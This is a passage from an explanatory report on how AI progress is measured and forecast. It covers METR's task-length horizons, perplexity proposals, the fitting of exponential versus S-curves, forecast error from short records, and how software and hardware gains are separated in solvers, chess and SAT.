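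Treating the horizon as a measure of intelligence also leads to odd conclusions. The horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that update would have added more capability than the whole history of computing before it.

The best defence of METR's method is that it measures tasks in hours, a unit that already has a meaning outside AI research. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. The unit also makes the trend robust to some large errors. If METR had timed people who were all twice as fast, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length do more harm, but the wide range of lengths limits their effect. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest,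 it would have added one spurious doubling to about thirteen, which changes the average doubling time by around 8 percent. METR makes the same argument in a note on the method's limits, but concedes that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, so errors there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The critics' argument would also count against Moore's law. Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed in 1999 that the usefulness of a technology grows only with its logarithm, so exponential progress in chips brings users linear gains. On this view, a doubling of transistors was never a doubling of usefulness, but few people would say that the doubling of transistor counts was an illusion. Similarly, the critics are right to dispute the claim that AI capability doubles every few months, but they have not refuted the claim that task length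 does.

It is less clear what the hours measure. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialized knowledge, so the horizon mixes length with other kinds of difficulty. This matters if you want to know how long a system can work without losing track of what it is doing, but it matters less if you treat the horizon as METR describes it, as a general measure of difficulty with human time as its unit.

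METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do. A system with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. Some work is worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and a 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to reliability at that level. METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI have grown more slowly than benchmark extrapolations implied.

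### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no human timings and no scoring of tasks. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To test it on unfamiliar text, take the probability p that it gave to each token that did come next:

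loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, and suggested that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Anyone with the model and the text can compute the loss exactly, and it doesn't saturate as test scores do. Eight days later, OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

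The loss has a true zero, but its halvings mean little. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell 20 percent, from 2.69 to 2.14. Over the same four years, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to solving open problems in mathematics.

No model can reach zero loss, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Nobody knows how much, as Pachocki acknowledged, so the halving time of the avoidable loss is uncertain too. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was 0.91. If the lowest possible loss is 0.6, the avoidable loss nearly halved, from 0.31 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lowest possible loss is 0.7, the avoidable loss fell by more than two-thirds, from 0.21 to 0.06.

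The loss also failed to reflect a long stretch of progress. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

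Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's own models, which Anthropic had scored on its internal version of the ECI:

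| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

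Kaplan also argued that a limit would give developers a reason to make the loss look worse. They could do that at little commercial cost, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on text with a Z would be infinite (−ln 0). An auditor would catch that trick easily but might miss subtler ones.

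Comparing companies is harder still, because the average loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage removes this difference, though both models must still be tested on the same text. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's tokens and test data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but Anthropic measured it on its own data and in its own units, so the figure doesn't show that Claude predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

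Pachocki had listed several of these problems himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of later training. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much one can conclude from the number. It is a weak standard for exponential progress, even though it is as easy to count as transistors.

### A procedure for choosing an indicator

1. State the claim with its unit, without words such as "capability" or "intelligence". "The cost of reaching this score halves every eight months" is a claim that someone can check.
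2. Move the zero and see whether the doubling time changes. If the zero is only a convention, report points per year. If the true floor is unknown, try several plausible values and give the range of results.
3. Plot the raw measurements next to the transformed ones. If only the transformed series is exponential, explain why its unit matters to someone who has never seen the chart.
4. Test the indicator on pairs of systems whose order is already clear from other evidence. Loss fails on GPT-4.5 and o3.
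5. Find out where the indicator stops working, such as the top of a test or the longest task in a set, and leave out or flag the points beyond it.
6. Fix the test data, the unit and the scoring rules before the next system arrives, and consider what its developer would gain by making the number look better or worse.

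## Fitting the curve and testing it against rivals

A doubling time comes from the slope of a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the data may not follow one. Estimating the slope and checking whether a straight line fits takes six steps.

1. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the indicator, log₂(indicator) = a + b × date. The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b.
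2. Report an interval with the estimate, and say which sources of error it covers.
3. Repeat the fit with different starting dates. Exponential growth gives roughly the same slope each time.
4. Fit rival curves to the same data: a straight line in the raw units, an S-curve that levels off, and a curve that grows faster than any exponential.
5. Compare the fits on a scale where the measurement error is about the same size for every point.
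6. Predict measurements that were not in the fit, and see which curve comes closest.

METR's time horizon makes a good worked case, because METR publishes its data and several researchers have reanalyzed it.

### METR's doubling times

Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate. On METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise, or 5.9 doublings, in 877 days, an average of 148 days per doubling. A regression uses every model that set a record when it came out, so the result depends less on any one of them.

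METR's first estimate was slower. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then compared the trends on the two sets, with 95 percent intervals for some of them:

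| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row of the new series reuses their old horizons. METR also rounds 196 days to seven months, though six and a half would be closer.

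The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its later end. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. Calculated from GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, the doubling time is 188 days with the original tasks and 148 with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

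METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and test runs at random and refitting the line. The interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time means that growth is between 5 and 11 times a year. This range shows how much the estimate might change with another set of similar tasks, but it doesn't account for the possibility that growth isn't exponential.

Moving the starting date from 2023 to 2024 shortens the estimated doubling time to 89 days, which is outside the interval for the 2023 estimate. If the horizon had grown exponentially at a constant rate, the three estimates in the table would roughly agree. Either growth sped up around 2024 or it has been faster than exponential throughout.

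According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the 2025 paper had already suggested a speed-up, but based on only six models. Epoch AI later tested four measures of AI progress for a change of pace and found a speed-up in three. The fourth had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect much. The three measures that sped up all focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best.

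Part of the speed-up may also come from the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time rises. The estimated difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The record-setting models passed through the flat range between 2023 and early 2025, just when growth seemed to quicken. But growth stayed fast beyond that range. The horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in November.

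*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review account of the update, which reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast doubling is therefore best established for work that a computer can check. According to the Newsroom America article, the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the later estimate for models since 2023 but much shorter than the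 original estimate of seven months. People who quote a doubling time should give the period it covers.

### How much the human timings matter

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans. Many of these times are uncertain, but METR treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

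The horizons themselves were much less robust. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Because such an error shifts every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time barely changes. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* notes that many curves other than the logistic one METR uses for success rates give the same exponential trend.

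METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who would have finished them faster than the people who timed the easier tasks would have. If so, the longest tasks are longer than METR's figures suggest, and the true doubling time is shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not released the necessary data.

### Readings near the ceiling

METR first warned about measurements above 16 hours when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model at about 16 hours. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 under timed conditions, and METR had estimated the times for the rest.

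The intervals widen well before the limit. Claude Opus 4.5's interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

A test's upper limit can easily look like a limit in the technology. If someone plotted every model beyond the test's range at 16 hours, the curve would flatten even if progress were speeding up. An analyst can record these models as "at least 16 hours" instead of leaving them out, and use a statistical method that accounts for lower bounds.

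### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Many technologies improve quickly and then level off. The usual S-curve is

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the turning point, at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − t₀)). That is an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / k.

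| Doubling times after the turning point | Exponential, as % of the ceiling | S-curve, as % of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| −1 | 50 | 33 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| +1 | 200 | 67 |
| +3 | 800 | 89 |

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential always equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 11 percent of its ceiling, it is 11 percent below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in measurements that are uncertain by a factor of two.

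The early data also barely constrain the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling L doubles and the turning point comes one doubling time later, the early part of the curve stays almost the same. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting an S-curve, since small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This also means that a good exponential fit can't rule out an S-curve that reaches its turning point next year.

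### A turning point in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the turning point had already passed. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. The models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. An S-curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling, so the fit implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

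Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, in minutes squared. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

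The single S-curve seems to fit much better, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because they chose the S-curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR chose its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm. The product of two exponentials in the bottom row can imitate METR's single exponential almost exactly, so it could hardly do so much worse if both fits had minimized the same error.

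A curve fitted to horizons in minutes follows the last few models closely, but it can be wrong about the early ones by a factor of ten with almost no effect on the total squared error. A fit in logarithms gives every doubling equal weight. Suppose a curve predicts half a minute for an old model whose measured horizon is 5 minutes, and 200 minutes for a new model measured at 170. In minutes, the errors are 4.5 and 30, so the new model's squared error is 44 times the old one's. In doublings, the errors are 3.3 and 0.23, so the old model's squared error is 200 times the new one's.

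A logarithmic scale suits METR's data better than a linear one, because the measurement error grows with the horizon. The confidence interval for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 8 minutes wide, while the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that typically misses by 5 minutes fits the recent models far more closely than METR can measure them, so its small error is only weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.

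Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown that doesn't depend on that fit. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from learning to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. They estimate that the first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that the second would reach its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning began to drive progress just as gains from basic training were running out, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough follows.

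The paper's general theorem covers the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. While all the curves are rising, their growth rates add up. Each curve stops contributing growth as it levels off, and the product goes flat after the last one turns. With two equal S-curves, growth on a logarithmic axis halves at the first turning point and ends soon after the second. The theorem describes a line that bends downwards, whereas METR's line has bent upwards since 2023. The fitted model avoids this conflict because its reasoning component starts only with the first reasoning models.

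Moore's law shows that successive S-curves can add up to a long exponential. Burg and Ausubel found such S-curves in chip density, where new techniques kept arriving for half a century. Ge and colleagues accept that AI progress might follow the same pattern, and they present a slowdown as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast. We can't tell from the shape of the curve so far whether another breakthrough will come.

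### What the 2026 measurements did to the forecasts

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1 and came out in late November 2025. Extending each of METR's three doubling times from that point gives forecasts that the next measurements can test:

| Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Forecast date for reaching 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6.9 hours | October 2026 |
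| 131 days | 7.8 hours | June 2026 |
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | April 2026 |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (5 to 66) | by 8 May 2026 |

The fastest trend came closest both times, but the evidence for it is weaker than this suggests because all three forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 lie within its interval and the starting value of 320 minutes is uncertain by a factor of about two. The slowest trend fits the measurements worst. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the pace of 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for the year, the researcher found them much too conservative.

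The single S-curve did worst. Its ceiling of three to four hours comes from the original tasks, and the new ones tend to give recent models longer horizons. Even if the ceiling rises by 55 percent, as GPT-5's horizon did, it reaches at most about five and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice that, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was higher still. These estimates make a turning point in June 2025 very hard to defend.

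The product of two S-curves has survived longer because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so measurements from the first half of that year can't distinguish between them. METR's November update came four months after the forecasts diverged. Newsroom America reported that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which doesn't support a plateau. But a trend fitted over several years would respond slowly to a slowdown that began in the summer, so measurements from 2027 will be a much better test.

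The data can't yet show whether growth is exponential or faster. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results on Time Horizon 1.1: an exponential, two that grow faster, and an S-curve. All four predicted results left out of the fitting about equally well. The exponential had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A METR researcher objected that data from before 2023 would favour the exponential or a slightly faster curve, but the four curves still scored about the same when those data were included.

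The forecasts from these curves soon diverge. Between November 2027 and September 2028, the exponential and the two faster curves all reach tasks that take a person a month. They reach tasks that take 125 years, a length some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, between December 2029 and July 2032. The S-curve almost never reaches either length.

### Testing the trend on real work

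A harder test uses tasks other than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula, odds = (h/t)^β, turns these figures into rough horizons. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, close to METR's pace, but is many times shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks.

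Progress was slower at higher reliability. Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March (β dropped from 1.0 to 0.66), so most of the improvement was on long tasks. The same formula gives an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. At that rate, the horizon would take 19 months to double. Two groups of long tasks are a weak basis for estimating success on 15-minute tasks, but Naam found a similar level in OpenAI's data. Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and estimated an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, about a thirty-third of what benchmark extrapolations implied.

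METR has found very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success rates on its own tasks and expects the same at higher rates. OpenAI's figures suggest that this similarity doesn't hold for everyday research. Anyone who extends METR's trend to real work therefore needs to state the success rate as well as the doubling time.

### Seven years of data against sixty

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies. For each past year, it fitted the formulas to the data up to that year and compared their forecasts with later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time, was nearly as accurate. The two gave similar forecasts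 because production had usually grown exponentially. If production stops growing exponentially, the forecasts diverge, and the one based on time alone becomes less trustworthy.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their model the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. An ordinary regression treats departures from the line as temporary, so it gives intervals that are too narrow if the shocks last. In the simplest version of the model, where the shocks are independent, a forecast τ years ahead from a record of m yearly changes has a typical error of

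σ × √(τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Farmer and Lafond tested a fuller version, with related shocks, on 53 technologies, and it predicted the spread of forecast errors well.

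METR's series covers about seven years, while the record of transistor counts covers about sixty. With yearly shocks of the same size, their typical errors would be:

| Years ahead | Seven-year record | Sixty-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6σ | 1.4σ |
| 5 | 2.9σ | 2.3σ |
| 10 | 4.9σ | 3.4σ |
| 20 | 8.8σ | 5.2σ |

A short record also gives a poor estimate of σ, which widens the interval further. Suppose the sixty-year and seven-year records both give an estimate of half a doubling a year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the 95 percent interval is about 3.4 doublings either way (a factor of 11) with the sixty-year record, and 6 doublings (a factor of 65) with the seven-year record.

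Half a doubling is probably too small for the time horizon, which has doubled an average of 1.9 times a year since 2019 but 4.1 times a year since 2024. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. Their model assumes a constant average rate, so it leaves out the risk that the trend is an S-curve about to flatten. For the next two years, the short record widens the interval fairly little, from 1.4 doublings either way to 2 with the same shocks. But a forecast of the time horizon for 2036 is far less reliable than Moore's law was over the same number of years.

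## Separating software from hardware in conventional programs

Someone who replaces both a computer and its programs after ten years sees one speed-up with two causes. The cleanest way to separate them is to run the old and new programs on the same machine, which gives the gain from software, and to run the same program on the old and new machines, which gives the gain from hardware. If T(program, machine) is the time a fixed task takes, then

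hardware factor = T(old, old) / T(old, new)

software factor = T(old, new) / T(new, new)

and the two multiply to give the total speed-up.

### From 82 years to one minute

The most quoted split between hardware and software gains comes from Martin Grötschel, a German optimization expert. In his example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold gain, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Over 15 years, that is 10 doublings for hardware, one every 18 months, and 15.4 for software, one every 12 months. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's science advisers, used the example to argue that progress in algorithms beats Moore's law, and *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson,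 2021) opens with that claim.

The problem was a linear program, in which a planner sets many quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to minimize a cost or maximize a profit. The goal and every limit on the plan are expressed as weighted sums of those quantities. Companies buy programs called solvers to find the best plan.

Grötschel's figures match a test by Robert Bixby, who helped develop the solver CPLEX and later ran its rival Gurobi. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes running the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 in November 2002, on a planning problem with 1.6 million variables. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. The 82 years is a calculated time, equal to 29.8 days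 multiplied by the hardware factor of 1,000. The software factor was therefore measured with the hardware held fixed, while the hardware factor looks like a round estimate.

Bixby also points out that the algorithm was the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947. So "better algorithms" here includes better ways of carrying out an old one.

Grötschel's problem shows that software can outpace hardware for fifteen years on a task that matters to industry. It doesn't show how fast solvers improved in general, because speed-ups vary enormously between problems. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, timed nine problems with an old solver on an old computer and a new solver on a new one, and found combined speed-ups ranging from a factor of 33 to a factor of 43,725. With that much variation, someone could choose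 a single example to support almost any conclusion. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought it very likely that someone had picked Grötschel's problem because it showed a large gain.

### Hundreds of problems instead of one

In tests on many linear programs, software and hardware contributed about equally to speed. Grace cites a later estimate by Bixby that algorithms had become 3,300 times faster and machines 1,600 times faster by 2004. Software therefore doubled in speed 11.7 times and hardware 10.6 times, whereas on Grötschel's problem software had about 50% more doublings than hardware. Koch and colleagues report that the average speed-up on 677 linear programs between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3 times, a doubling every 40 months, but that it exceeded 20 times for models with more than 500,000 constraints.

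The trend broke after 2004. In 2015 Bixby wrote that there had been little progress in linear programming algorithms since then. A planner who extrapolated Grötschel's yearly doubling from 2003 would have been badly wrong within a few years.

Progress lasted longer on mixed integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. A solver first ignores that requirement. If the answer includes 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and repeats this until it can prove that it has found the best plan. The number of branches can become enormous, so ruling out branches early can save a vast amount of work.

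Bixby ran successive versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 such problems from real users, with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each. Multiplying the speed-ups from version to version gave a total of 29,530 times, or a doubling every 13 months. But Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions, which found an average speed-up of only 67.9 times, or a doubling every 32 months.

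The two results probably differ because the solvers left some problems unfinished. If every version had solved every problem, multiplying the geometric mean speed-ups between successive versions would give the same result as comparing the first and last versions directly. But the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the time limit, and the 2007 version solved 67 percent. A direct comparison that counts an unfinished problem as taking 30,000 seconds hides most of the gain on it. Multiplying the speed-ups can recover some of that gain, but the result then depends on which problems are included at each step.

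In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) extended Bixby's series to 21 years and again found a doubling every 13 months. Over the same period, Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500, or a doubling every two years. They warned that Bixby had designed the test and was selling one of the solvers, and that this was the fastest long-run algorithmic progress they knew of in a related field.

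### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. For each test problem, they ran the fastest old solver, from about 2001, and the fastest new one, from about 2020, on the same computer. To measure hardware progress, they ran unchanged solver code on a Pentium III and on a modern processor, where it ran about 20 times faster. The speed-up ranged from about 15 to 47 times depending on the problem, and halved when other programs kept the rest of the processor busy.

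On problems that both generations could solve within a day, software improvements made solving linear programs about 9 times faster and solving mixed integer programs about 50 times faster. Over twenty years, that is a doubling in speed every 76 months for linear programs and every 43 months for mixed integer programs, compared with every 56 months for hardware.

Software leads on mixed integer programs partly because hardware improved slowly by this measure. The 20-fold hardware gain over twenty years is far below Moore's law because it leaves out the extra cores that chipmakers added after clock speeds levelled off. The new solvers could use up to eight cores and most of the old ones only one, so some of the 50-fold "software" gain comes from hardware that the old programs couldn't use. Solver companies had also tuned their recent products on the public test problems, which favours the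 new generation.

The average leaves out the most important gain. Of 240 problems in a standard test set, 149 defeated every old solver for a full day on a modern computer, while the new solvers typically needed 104 seconds. Dividing a day by 104 seconds would give a speed-up of 830, but Koch and colleagues reject that figure because the analyst can make it as large as desired. They show this by calculating the speed-up on the whole set with different time limits, and with different penalties for an unsolved problem:

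| Time limit | Unsolved problem counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers and problems are the same in every cell, so anyone quoting an average speed-up should state how many problems the old program failed to solve and how those problems count in the average.

### Chess on equal machines

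A chess game ends in a win, draw or loss, so researchers can't simply compare programs' running times. They can instead give the old program more computing time until it plays as well as the new one. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports such a test of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. This is five doublings in eight years, or one every 19 months. Over the same years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which is three doublings, or one every 32 months.

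By this count, software supplied five of the eight doublings. The post itself attributes 50 to 70 percent of the progress to algorithms, based on rating points. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the ratio could differ in slower games. The method also fails when the programs are too unequal in strength. A much older program, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 of its games against modern Stockfish, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much.

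The opposite test is to run a new program on an old machine. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, modern Stockfish reaches the same level on an ordinary 100-megahertz PC from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that on a 1997 PC, Stockfish 8 would lose only about 400 of its 3,400 rating points.

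Historical rating lists are harder to interpret because machines and programs often changed together. Grace describes a large jump in a Swedish list in 2008, when the testers moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Lists that kept the same hardware also jumped, but by less, so both changes seem to have contributed.

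### Old solvers on new machines, and the reverse

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran all four combinations of old and new programs and machines. Their task was satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula built from true-or-false variables, decide whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. The experiment pitted new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III against old solvers on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number that at least one of three solvers managed:

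| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old (1996 to 2003) | 87 | 124 |
| New (2016 to 2019) | 124 | 198 |

As a group, new solvers on a twenty-year-old machine solved 124 problems, the same number as twenty-year-old solvers on a new machine. Individually, the new solvers on the old machine did slightly better, solving 47 percent of the problems on average against 40 percent. The tie can't give a doubling time, because a count of solved problems doesn't measure how much faster the software or hardware became. The new solvers on the new machine also solved nearly all 200 problems, so the set may be too easy to show further progress.

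### Why the shares may not separate

The SAT results also show why software's share of progress may have no single value. The new solvers on the new machine solved 111 more problems than the old solvers on the old machine. Upgrading the hardware first adds 37 problems, and upgrading the software then adds 74. In the reverse order, the software adds 37 and the hardware adds 74. Whichever upgrade comes second accounts for two-thirds of the gain, because each makes the other more useful.

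The gain from a better algorithm often depends on the hardware, because the gain is largest on large problems, which only large machines can hold. For example, a simple sorting method needs about n² steps to sort n items, while a better one needs about n × log₂ n. The better method takes about a hundredth as many steps for a thousand items, and about one fifty-thousandth as many for a million. A computer with room for only a thousand items would never show most of that gain.

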